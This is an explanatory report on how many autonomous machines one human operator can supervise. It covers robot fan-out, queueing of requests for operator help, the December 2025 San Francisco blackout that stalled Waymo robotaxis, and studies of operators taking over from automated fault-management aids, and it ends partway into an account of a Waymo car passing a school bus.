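Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a robot at a random place in the maze, gave it a random goal and timed it until it got stuck. These times were consistently longer than the neglect times of robots that people were running. Videotapes showed that people redirected a robot when they saw a dead end ahead. They also set it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with difficult ones. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives the next command. Dividing activity time by interaction time gave a fan-out much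 closer to what they observed.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) models how long a robot can operate by itself separately from how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's real ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In the paper's own experiment, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model's estimates were closer.

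If a robot can work for ten minutes and needs two minutes of instruction, the standard formula gives a fan-out of 6. If its operator expects trouble after four minutes and checks on it then, the fan-out is 3, and improving the robot's navigation won't raise it until the operator trusts the improvement. Too much confidence presumably wastes time too, since the robot would stand idle after ten minutes while its operator assumed it was still working.

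### The habitat's operator

At the invented habitat, a module works normally until a fault needs a person, so the average time between such faults can serve as its neglect time. This is 10 hours under direct control. Under delegated control, the modules clear three out of four faults themselves, so each module needs a person once every 40 hours on average.

| | Direct remote control | Delegated control |
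|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour, whole site | 2 | 0.5 |
| Operator minutes per hour, whole site | 20 | 10 |
| Interventions in 1,000 hours | 2,000 | 500 |
| Operator hours in 1,000 hours | 333 | 167 |
| Neglect time of one module | 600 minutes | 2,400 minutes |
| Interaction effort per repair | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Attention demand of one module | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Fan-out | 61 | 121 |

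Delegation cuts the number of interventions by 75% but the operator's time by only 50%, because each remaining intervention takes twice as long. Reporting only the number of interventions would make the time saved look 1.5 times as large as it is.

The time saved depends on the share of faults that still reach a person and how much longer each of them takes. Here, a quarter of faults reach the operator and each takes twice as long, so the operator spends half as much time on repairs (0.25 × 2). If an escalated fault took four times as long as a fault under direct control, the operator would still spend 20 minutes an hour on repairs, despite handling a quarter as many. If the modules cleared only 40% of faults and escalated ones still took twice as long, interventions would fall by 40% but the operator's time on repairs would rise by 20%.

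The fan-outs of 61 and 121 are upper limits that no real site would reach. An operator with 61 modules under direct control would spend every minute on repairs, and because faults arrive at random, modules would be waiting for a busy operator long before the site grew that large. The example also assumes the operator does nothing between faults. If the operator checked each of the 20 modules for 30 seconds an hour, the checks would take 10 minutes, the same time as all the escalated repairs together, and an intervention count would not include them.

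### Fewer interventions that take more time

In a study of sidewalk delivery robots, the estimated number of takeovers and the time they took moved in opposite directions. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, built a system in which the robot steers itself and a person can correct it by typing an instruction, drawing a path on the video or pointing an arrow. To estimate how much human help it would need, they replayed recorded street scenes and gave the robot deliberately noisy destinations. Software then checked at each step whether a person would have had to take over, either because the planned path ran into an obstacle or because it departed from the human driver's actual route. They repeated the calculation for different assumed lengths of takeover. The rates below are their figures converted to takeovers per minute.

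| Assumed length of a full takeover | Takeovers per minute | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 17.9 | 6.0% |
| 1 second | 9.1 | 14.9% |
| 2 seconds | 7.0 | 22.4% |
| 3 seconds | 5.9 | 28.0% |

As takeovers grew longer, their number fell by two-thirds, while the share of time under human control more than quadrupled. The number fell because any further trouble while a person is already driving counts as part of the same takeover. No real operators took part, and the researchers chose 29 scenes for being eventful, so the rates are no guide to ordinary streets. But the two measures would still move in opposite directions wherever people stay in control for a while after stepping in, because of how takeovers are counted.

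The reverse also occurs in the same data. When full takeovers lasted two seconds, letting the person give instructions instead of driving cut the time under human control from 22.4% to 12.5%, but raised the number of separate takeovers from about 7 a minute to about 10. The paper's headline figure is nevertheless a 44% reduction in the frequency of takeovers. That figure counts the control steps, at five a second, in which a person was involved, so it reflects time under human control more than the number of takeovers.

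Ma and colleagues also ran a pilot on real pavements, over 16 routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres. AURA needed human control for 1.7% of the time, compared with 14.6% for CityWalker and 16.9% for a rival system based on Google's Gemini. Although the two rivals had similar shares of human control, the paper reports 48 emergency interventions per 100 metres for CityWalker and 256 for the Gemini system. A person seems unlikely to make more than two separate decisions per metre, so this count too may be of very brief corrections or single control steps.

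### Where the saved attention goes

Fan-out assumes that the operator can spend the saved time on something else. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this fairly directly with a simulated robot arm on the Moon. Sixteen people moved rocks onto a platform in virtual reality. In one mode they drove the arm by joystick throughout. In the other they selected a rock by looking at it and pressing a button, and the arm picked it up by itself. They then chose where to put it in the same way.

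In some trials, people also had to respond to spoken messages that arrived every 8 to 15 seconds. The harder version mixed "temperature high" and "oxygen low" alerts, each with its own button. This is the same secondary-task method, using life-support alarms instead of mental arithmetic.

| | Joystick | Gaze and confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rock | 47.7 seconds | 18.4 seconds |
| Self-rated workload, from 0 to 100 | 32.5 | 18.3 |
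| Accuracy and speed of responses to messages | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Average error, 10-centimetre target | 2.4 centimetres | 4.1 centimetres |
| Rocks placed within that target | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |

Delegating the arm's movements more than halved the time per rock and reduced reported workload, but it did not measurably improve performance on the monitoring task. People responded accurately to that task in both modes, which left little room for improvement. On the easier placement task, the harder messages slowed people by an average of 20% with the joystick and 7% with gaze control. People seem to have put the alarms ahead of the rocks, so scoring only the monitoring task would have missed the benefit of delegation.

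The eye-tracking data also show that people didn't neglect the arm in the sense the formula requires. They spent less time looking at the gripper (8% against 32%) and more looking at the platform where the rock would land (39% against 20%). They only had to give two confirmations per rock, but they still did much of the watching. An operator with two such arms might therefore get less than twice as much done.

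The joystick was better at precise placement, where people could make small corrections until they let go of the rock. The study probably also overstates the benefits of delegation somewhat, since the simulator gave the arm each rock's exact position. A real arm would have to estimate positions from its cameras, and the operator would have to step in when it made mistakes.

### When it is better to wait

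A robot swarm is a large group in which each robot follows simple rules about its neighbours. For a while, a swarm can do better the longer its operator leaves it alone, whereas everything so far assumes that a machine does worse. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues named this effect neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012).

If an operator tells a swarm flying north to turn east, some robots receive the order directly and the rest turn as they notice their neighbours turning, so the group needs perhaps 30 seconds to settle. If the operator sees a ragged formation after 10 seconds and sends a correction, part of the swarm will still be reacting to the first order while the rest reacts to the second. The group may then split, or take longer to settle than if the operator had done nothing. Communication delay makes it easier to correct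 too early, as it does when an operator steers a single rover.

A swarm operator needs to know the earliest useful moment to step in as well as the latest acceptable one. An operator who steps in often may be causing some of the trouble that the interventions are meant to fix. The same could happen at the habitat if an impatient operator took over a module that was halfway through restarting its own pump. The repair would be counted as an intervention, with no record that the module hadn't needed one.

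### AI software agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission by default before it takes actions such as running a command. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) found that new users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does in reply to one message), compared with 5% for new users.

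Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than less experienced users did. But if approving an action also counts as an intervention, they probably intervened less often overall, because more of their sessions ran without permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That's plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who found it frustrating may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

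OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range had needed a person to intervene. Driverless-car companies, by contrast, refuse to publish how often their staff step in.

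OpenAI's figure isn't enough to work out how many agents one researcher could run. If a six-hour task needs one five-minute correction, the formula gives a fan-out of about 72. If it needs a ten-minute discussion every half hour, the fan-out is 3. Both tasks would count in OpenAI's figure as successes with human help. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, some of which might have succeeded if a person had stepped in.

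## How long a system waits for an operator to respond

If two modules fail an hour apart, an operator can help each one immediately. If they fail in the same minute, one has to wait, though the operator's total workload is the same. Intervention counts and operator hours don't show this delay because they measure how much attention machines need but not when they need it.

Under delegated control, the wait for a free operator often takes up most of the response time. In the coolant pump example, it took 19 of the 36 minutes between the module's request and the operator's command. The signal's round trip is likely to take longer than this wait only at distances like that to Mars.

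### One operator and one queue

Queueing theory, first developed for telephone exchanges, predicts the wait from two rates. The arrival rate, λ (lambda), is the average number of requests that reach the operator per hour. The service rate, μ (mu), is the average number the operator can clear per hour of continuous work. Their ratio, λ/μ, is the utilisation, the share of time the operator is busy.

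For a single operator with random faults and exponential repair times, as at the invented habitat, the average time before the operator starts on a fault is:

mean wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

A new fault waits for every repair ahead of it, and each takes 1/μ hours on average. The repair in progress also has 1/μ hours left on average, because with exponential repair times, a repair that has already lasted ten minutes has as long left, on average, as one that has just begun. The average number of faults in the system, including the one under repair, is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a fault spends there, or λ × (wait + 1/μ). The average wait equals that number multiplied by 1/μ, and solving this equation for the wait gives the formula.

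| | Direct remote control | Delegated control |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that reach the operator (λ) | 2 an hour | 0.5 an hour |
| Repairs the operator can complete (μ) | 6 an hour | 3 an hour |
| Utilisation | 33% | 17% |
| Mean wait | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Faults that find the operator free | 67% | 83% |
| Mean wait of the other faults | 15 minutes | 24 minutes |

Delegation halved the operator's time on repairs but cut the mean wait by only 20%. Fewer faults had to queue, but those that did waited behind longer repairs. A module that needed help while the operator was busy waited 24 minutes on average under delegated control, compared with 15 under direct control.

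The four-minute figure covers only escalated faults. The modules clear the other three-quarters without waiting for a person, so the mean wait across all faults under delegated control is one minute, and a site could honestly report either number.

### When faults come faster

The average wait grows faster than the workload. The formula can also be written as the average repair time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the utilisation, or the share of time the operator is busy. At 50% utilisation, the average wait is as long as one average repair. At 80% it is four times as long, at 90% nine times and at 95% 19 times.

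Suppose a dust storm raises the habitat's faults from 2 to 5 an hour.

| | Faults that reach the operator | Repairs the operator can complete | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 5 an hour | 6 an hour | 83% | 50 minutes |
| Delegated control, modules clear 75% | 1.25 an hour | 3 an hour | 42% | 14 minutes |
| Delegated control, modules clear 25% | 3.75 an hour | 3 an hour | 125% | Grows without limit |

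Under direct control, a system waits ten times as long for an operator when there are two and a half times as many faults. The wait grows much less under delegated control, as long as the modules still clear 75% of their faults.

If dust jams the same valve in every module, and the automatic repair depends on that valve, the repair will fail across the whole site. This is a common-cause failure, where one event disables many units at once. If the modules then clear only 25% of their faults, 3.75 faults an hour reach an operator who can clear 3. The backlog grows by about 0.75 faults an hour, so after eight hours about six are waiting, and a new fault has to wait two hours. Under direct control, the operator would be slow in the same storm but would keep up, as long as the storm didn't also lengthen those repairs.

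The formula gives the long-run average wait, so it overstates the effect of a short surge. The 50-minute wait would take many hours to build up. If the common-cause failure lasted only an hour, it would add about one fault to the queue, and the operator would soon catch up.

### Fan-out with waiting included

The fan-out formula assumes that a machine gets attention as soon as it needs it. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo) reports that Cummings and colleagues extended the formula to include waiting times and performance measures, to estimate the best number of robots for a task.

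In addition to the time a machine waits in the queue, an operator who switches between machines needs time to regain awareness of each one. This time adds to the interaction effort because it occupies the operator. For the robot that worked for eight minutes after two minutes of instruction, if the operator needed an extra minute to recall what it was doing, the fan-out would fall from 5 to 3.7.

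Waiting in the queue takes up the machine's time but not the operator's, so it doesn't change how many machines would fill the operator's day. It does limit how many are worth adding. If the habitat's managers accepted a mean wait of up to 10 minutes, one operator could look after 30 modules under direct control and 40 under delegated control, compared with 61 and 121 under the ordinary formula, which leaves out waiting. With waiting included, delegation lets one person run a third more modules rather than twice as many.

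### What more operators change

A second operator shortens the mean wait by far more than half. Under direct control with 5 faults an hour, two operators sharing one queue would cut it from 50 minutes to about 2, because a new fault would find both of them busy about a quarter of the time. If each took charge of ten modules instead, the mean wait would be about 7 minutes, since one could be idle while faults queued for the other. In the common-cause failure, a second operator would keep the backlog from growing without limit and hold the mean wait to about 13 minutes.

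On an ordinary day, the second operator would look like a waste of money, because one person under delegated control is busy only a sixth of the time, and two would each be busy a twelfth.

Whetten and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment where 48 novices, working alone or in pairs, directed simulated robots searching for mines. In the harder version, with 14 robots, pairs found about 30 mines on average and people working alone found 28. The researchers attributed the small difference to the remaining mines becoming harder to find as the search went on. Each member of a pair ran over 35% fewer robots than someone working alone. But people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental effort and time pressure.

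The second person added little to the number of mines found or to fan-out. They did add spare capacity, but the search couldn't use it. Whetten and colleagues then ran a computer simulation and concluded that teams with spare capacity can outperform teams working at or near their limit. The simulation relied on idealised neglect and interaction times, so it supports the principle better than it supports any particular staffing level.

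### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A close real counterpart to the habitat's common-cause failure occurred on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis sat at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

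A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the confirmation requests came in a spike. Agents fell behind, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

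At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes and said that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 of these retrievals and says that first responders handled at least two. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

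SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stoppages, not cars. One car can stop several times, and Waymo had just over 3,000 cars across six cities two months later, so 1,500 cars in San Francisco would have been about half its fleet.

City staff also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests from its cars, so reporting a blocked street took longer when many streets were blocked.

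According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service the next day. The blackout also forced the city's rail systems to cut back.

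### Why the queue built up

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" and didn't appear to be a software failure in the cars. The habitat example shows how both can be true. Each car followed a reasonable rule, but the rule depended on someone being free to answer, and one event caused many cars to request help at once.

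Waymo's published figures don't fully explain the backlog, though. If all 7,000 crossings happened within three hours and each needed a confirmation, which probably overstates the number of requests from crossings, agents would have received about 39 requests a minute. With 70 agents on duty, the number Waymo reported two months later, they would have fallen behind only if each request took nearly two minutes. But Waymo says these interactions typically last seconds. The requests may have taken much longer than usual or come in sharper bursts, or only some of the agents may have been able to handle them. Cars stuck in traffic may also have sent repeated requests. Waymo hasn't released the data needed to tell which of these explanations is right.

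The order in which agents helped the cars may also have mattered. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The habitat's operator can take faults in the order they arrive because one broken module doesn't trap another, but an agent who helps a blocked car before the one blocking it may achieve nothing.

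A car waiting for an agent in the middle of an intersection can also lengthen the queue, because it obstructs the cars behind it and some of those may then need help. The standard formula treats arrivals as independent of the length of the queue, so it would underestimate the wait in such a jam.

### Waymo's changes and the city's criticism

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. It updated the software across its fleet so that cars know when they are in an area with a power outage and can cross dark intersections more decisively. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that the company could now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This lowers the arrival rate λ across the whole fleet at once, whereas an extra agent can answer only one request at a time.

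The change also removes a safety check. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars sometimes ask for help as an extra precaution, even when they could confidently proceed. If agents nearly always confirmed the car's plan, little safety is lost by dropping the check, but if they sometimes prevented a mistake, Waymo has given up some safety at each intersection to block fewer streets. Markey asked what share of requests lead to human input that changes a car's plan, but Waymo withheld the figure as confidential.

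Waymo also promised to triage operational problems, give hotline staff more training, and keep a line of communication open during large events. The triage and the open line change who gets help first but don't necessarily add people to give it. The city's legislators asked when Waymo would increase its capacity to respond, and its representatives declined to answer.

They also declined to say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, or how many remote operators there were per car in operation. The company had also given few details at a state hearing in January, where a representative referred to a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

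At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and accepted responsibility for the communication failures. It also agreed with the city that first responders were too often left to move disabled cars. City officials called Waymo's response times unacceptably slow and unreliable. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, Hatlestad (2026), a campaigner who argues against relying on robotaxis, notes that Waymo redacts the length of stoppages from the public version of its reports to the state. Outsiders can therefore count the stops on 20 December but can't work out how long a typical car waited.

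Zoox, another driverless taxi company, described a different safeguard in its letter to Markey. It says it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if they become too busy, will call in more staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road before a queue builds up limits the number of requests without leaving the cars to handle problems without help. Waymo also took cars off the road on 20 December, but only after the streets had filled.

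Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, when heavy rain flooded the streets and cars blocked intersections, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. The article doesn't indicate that the remote agents were overloaded. But the flooding was again one event that disrupted many cars at the same time, and an update about power outages wouldn't have helped.

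### What 70 agents for 3,000 cars can show

Waymo's staffing figures from February 2026 show that people aren't driving the cars remotely. Waymo reports more than 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride, even if they are never idle.

Human Progress (2026) goes further and concludes from the ratio that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without asking for human input. That may well be true, but the ratio doesn't show it. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are moving at any moment, or 17 per agent. If each asked for help once an hour and occupied an agent for a minute, 20 of the 70 agents would be busy. If each asked every five minutes and needed 15 seconds, 60 would be busy. Both patterns fit Waymo's figures, but the agents could handle three times as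 many requests in the first case, while a 20% increase would overwhelm them in the second.

Waymo adds that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. This keeps the queue short on a normal day, but it also means that requests could far outnumber answers. The workload could jump if something stopped the cars from resolving their own requests, as the blackout may have done.

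Waymo's 70 agents can each take only the types of request they have a certificate for, and only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and calls with the police. As with the habitat's two operators, who have ten modules each, one group can have a queue while another has nothing to do.

The ratio is most informative about the worst case, when every car asks for help at once. With one agent for every three cars, which Human Progress says Chinese regulators long required before loosening the rule, the last car would wait while the agent helped two others, and with one for every 43, it would wait for 42. A local emergency would cause shorter waits, since agents everywhere could help the cars in one city, but a faulty software update could still make the whole fleet ask at once.

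Waymo's fleet has grown since February. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) put it at about 4,000 cars and more than 500,000 paid rides a week in September. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from a car-enthusiast website, gives 4,488 cars, based on later recall filings. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would cover about 64 cars. Waits wouldn't necessarily be longer, because Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile than they used to. But without a current count of agents or any count of requests, outsiders can't tell whether the agents have more or less spare capacity than in December 2025.

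### Rules on response times

California has since required driverless-vehicle companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, and the provisions on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The 53-minute hold in San Francisco was more than a hundred times the 30-second limit.

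Local officials can also send companies an electronic message that marks an area as off limits. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area and stay out of it. One instruction reaches every car, so the cars don't have to queue for an agent. This may work less well for a car that has already stopped because its software can't determine how to proceed.

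Both limits apply to messages from emergency officials, but not to the wait between a car's request and an agent's answer, which caused the trouble in December. Senator Markey's office (2026) has said he will introduce a federal bill with standards for remote staff's qualifications, for reporting, and for the latency between cars and staff. If the bill measures latency as signal time, a company could comply while its cars wait half an hour for a free agent. A limit on the time from a car's request to a person's answer would also cover the queue.

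## What happens when an operator takes over from automation

An operator who answers quickly may still take a long time to understand the fault, or may misunderstand it. In the invented habitat, an escalated repair takes 20 minutes instead of 10 to allow for slow diagnosis, but the operator gets every repair right. Real operators make mistakes, some of them caused by the automation that was supposed to help.

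### From the alarm to the first command

In the coolant pump example, the module asked for help at 12:06 and the operator sent a command at 12:42. Between those times the operator had to do five things:

1. Notice that the module needs help. Someone who has watched quiet screens for hours is waiting for an alarm, and may miss a fault that doesn't raise one.
2. Look at the right readings, out of the many that the module sends.
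3. Reconstruct what the module has already done. The readings after 12:06 show the effects of the fault and of the failed restart together.
4. Decide what to do. If the module offers a diagnosis, accepting it is quicker than checking it.
5. Act, which means remembering the commands and how the module responds to them.

An operator who has been repairing the modules by hand already knows much about what the system is doing and where it is heading, which researchers call situation awareness. Long inactivity reduces this knowledge, so the operator has more to look up and reconstruct. Inactivity can also weaken manual skill, and a long run of correct diagnoses from the automation encourages the operator to accept the next one without checking it.

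At the habitat, the difficult faults occur equally often under direct and delegated control. But under delegated control, the operator no longer does the 1,500 ordinary repairs in 1,000 hours that would have kept them familiar with the modules.

In *Fault management in supervisory control*, 39 students on maritime courses diagnosed disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The students took longer to solve problems because of the false alarms. They also tended to deal with disturbances one at a time, which worked badly when one fault spread to other parts of the system.

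### A simulated life-support system

In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002), people supervised a simulated system that automatically controlled a spacecraft's atmosphere, a task closely resembling the supervision of an unattended module. When a fault occurred, software helped them at one of three levels of automation. At the low level, a computerised guide led the operator through the search for the fault. At the medium level, the software diagnosed the fault and advised on the recovery. At the high level, it diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto. The support failed completely in 10% of the trials.

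While the automated support worked, people diagnosed faults more accurately, found them faster and reported a lower workload. When it failed, the time needed to identify a fault increased more at the medium level of automation than at the high level, although the researchers had expected the people with the most automation to do worst. The record of which information people looked at suggests a reason. People at the high level didn't have to carry out the recovery, and they used the spare attention to assess the fault themselves.

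*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) questions the comparison for two reasons. People at the high level of automation had a fixed interval in which to veto, so they worked under different time pressure, and practice strongly affected the results. The paper reports a new experiment on a revised version of the simulator, with 56 engineering students in four groups of 14.

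The students trained for a day and then supervised the system for five blocks of 40 minutes. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, one group continued by hand while the others had an automated aid. The aid gave one group a diagnosis and another a diagnosis and a list of actions. For the last group, it also carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it. It was right 18 times in a row, and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

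| What the aid did | Time to identify a fault | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds | 5 of 14 |

When the aids gave correct diagnoses, all three aided groups identified about 100% of the faults, compared with 91% for the students working by hand. When the diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it, while only one of the 14 working by hand got the same fault wrong. The differences between the three aids were not significant, so even an aid that only offered a diagnosis misled students.

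Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and the other seven had skipped some. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings disagreed with the aid, while the others gave each reading the same few seconds as before. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. An employer who checked only which screens were opened would conclude that these 11 had done their job.

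Suppose the habitat's modules misdiagnose one in ten of the faults they escalate, or 50 in 1,000 hours. If the operator follows wrong diagnoses as often as the students did, about 21 repairs will start with the wrong fix. Redoing them at 20 minutes each adds only 7 hours to the operator's 167, but 21 modules stay broken for at least twice as long as they should, and the wrong fixes might cause further damage.

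In the last block, when everyone went back to manual work, the aided students diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. While dealing with a fault, the two groups who had kept making the repairs themselves controlled the oxygen considerably better than in the first block, while the group whose aid had made the repairs controlled it slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak. Still, the students got worse only at the part of the job they had stopped doing, and after just two hours with the aid. The experiment can't show what months of inactivity would do.

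### Eighteen experiments together

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues tested it by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation ranges from −1, where more automation always goes with worse performance, to +1, where it always goes with better performance.

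| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | 12 |

Automation's gains in routine performance are better established than its losses when an operator takes over. Of the nine experiments on failures, five found that more automation made the takeover worse, three found essentially no effect and one found that it made the takeover better. An experiment with a simulated robot arm, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, found both the largest loss of awareness and the largest gains in routine performance.

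Onnasch and colleagues looked separately at six experiments that compared software that only analysed the situation with software that also chose the action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. They concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if a bad takeover would have serious consequences. The −0.90 is weak evidence for that advice, though, because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by the same Berlin group, and one of them is the 56-student study.

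Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students working on simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this type fit complex workplaces, but they accept that the selection of experiments was reasonable. They object that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways, so designers should build principles from evidence instead of deducing them from a general model. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the trade-off model and argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of it can answer some of the concerns about its use in design.

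Research on cars suggests that the loss depends partly on how people use the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers of automated cars who were busy with something other than driving were less aware than manual drivers. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior*, describe the research on partly automated driving as mixed, with some studies finding that drivers look away from the road much more and others not. This fits the spacecraft experiment, where people did better when software freed their attention because they used it to deal with the fault. An operator with 20 modules would probably give that attention to the other 19 instead.

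### Stepping in too soon, or in the wrong place

Operators sometimes have to decide whether a machine needs help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this with 27 people who watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same run and the same planned failure. Each person could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

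The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Experienced operators also pointed the robot away from where it had got stuck. Novices and intermediates often left it facing the wrong way, and in one tunnel they sent it into a narrow passage. The robot did not cover significantly more ground after a novice's help than it did with no help. Novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and higher than intermediates (4.2).

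In one tunnel the robot did better alone than with human help. It did not get stuck until near the end, when it turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a short new one. Only a few people noticed the wrong turn. The others were presumably watching for a robot that had stopped, the easiest problem to see.

The comparison between groups is fragile because only five operators were experienced. The analysis also treats all 108 results as independent, although they came from 27 people who each did four tunnels, so the differences look more certain than they are. Counting interventions would give a novice's useless waypoint the same weight as one that rescues the robot.

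### Stopping a robot by voice

An operator can sometimes prevent harm without understanding the fault. In *HATS* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one person directly controlled two robot arms while an AI agent ran two more beside them. The person could interrupt the agent by speaking. Saying "stop" halted both of the agent's arms, cancelled the rest of their plan and returned them to their starting positions.

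In tests designed to produce collisions, these spoken interventions prevented them 90% of the time, while the version without supervision failed every time. A transcription error by the speech recognition software caused the only failure with supervision, and one failure at that success rate implies about ten trials. Because the researchers set up the collisions, the tests don't measure how often they would happen in ordinary work.

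The speech software took about 1.5 seconds to recognise a command. An arm moving at 20 centimetres a second would travel 30 centimetres in that time, so the operator has to anticipate a collision. Lin and colleagues kept a physical emergency stop as a last resort.

The operator in this test had an easier job than the habitat operator. They were already working in the same space as the agent's arms, so they didn't have to rebuild their awareness of the scene. Halting an arm also skips the hardest steps of a takeover, since the operator only has to notice the danger and speak. Diagnosis can wait because a stopped arm is usually safe. In the habitat, the emergency is a stopped coolant pump, and halting the module's automatic repair would only use up the time left to fix it.

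### The Waymo car and the school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required traffic to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

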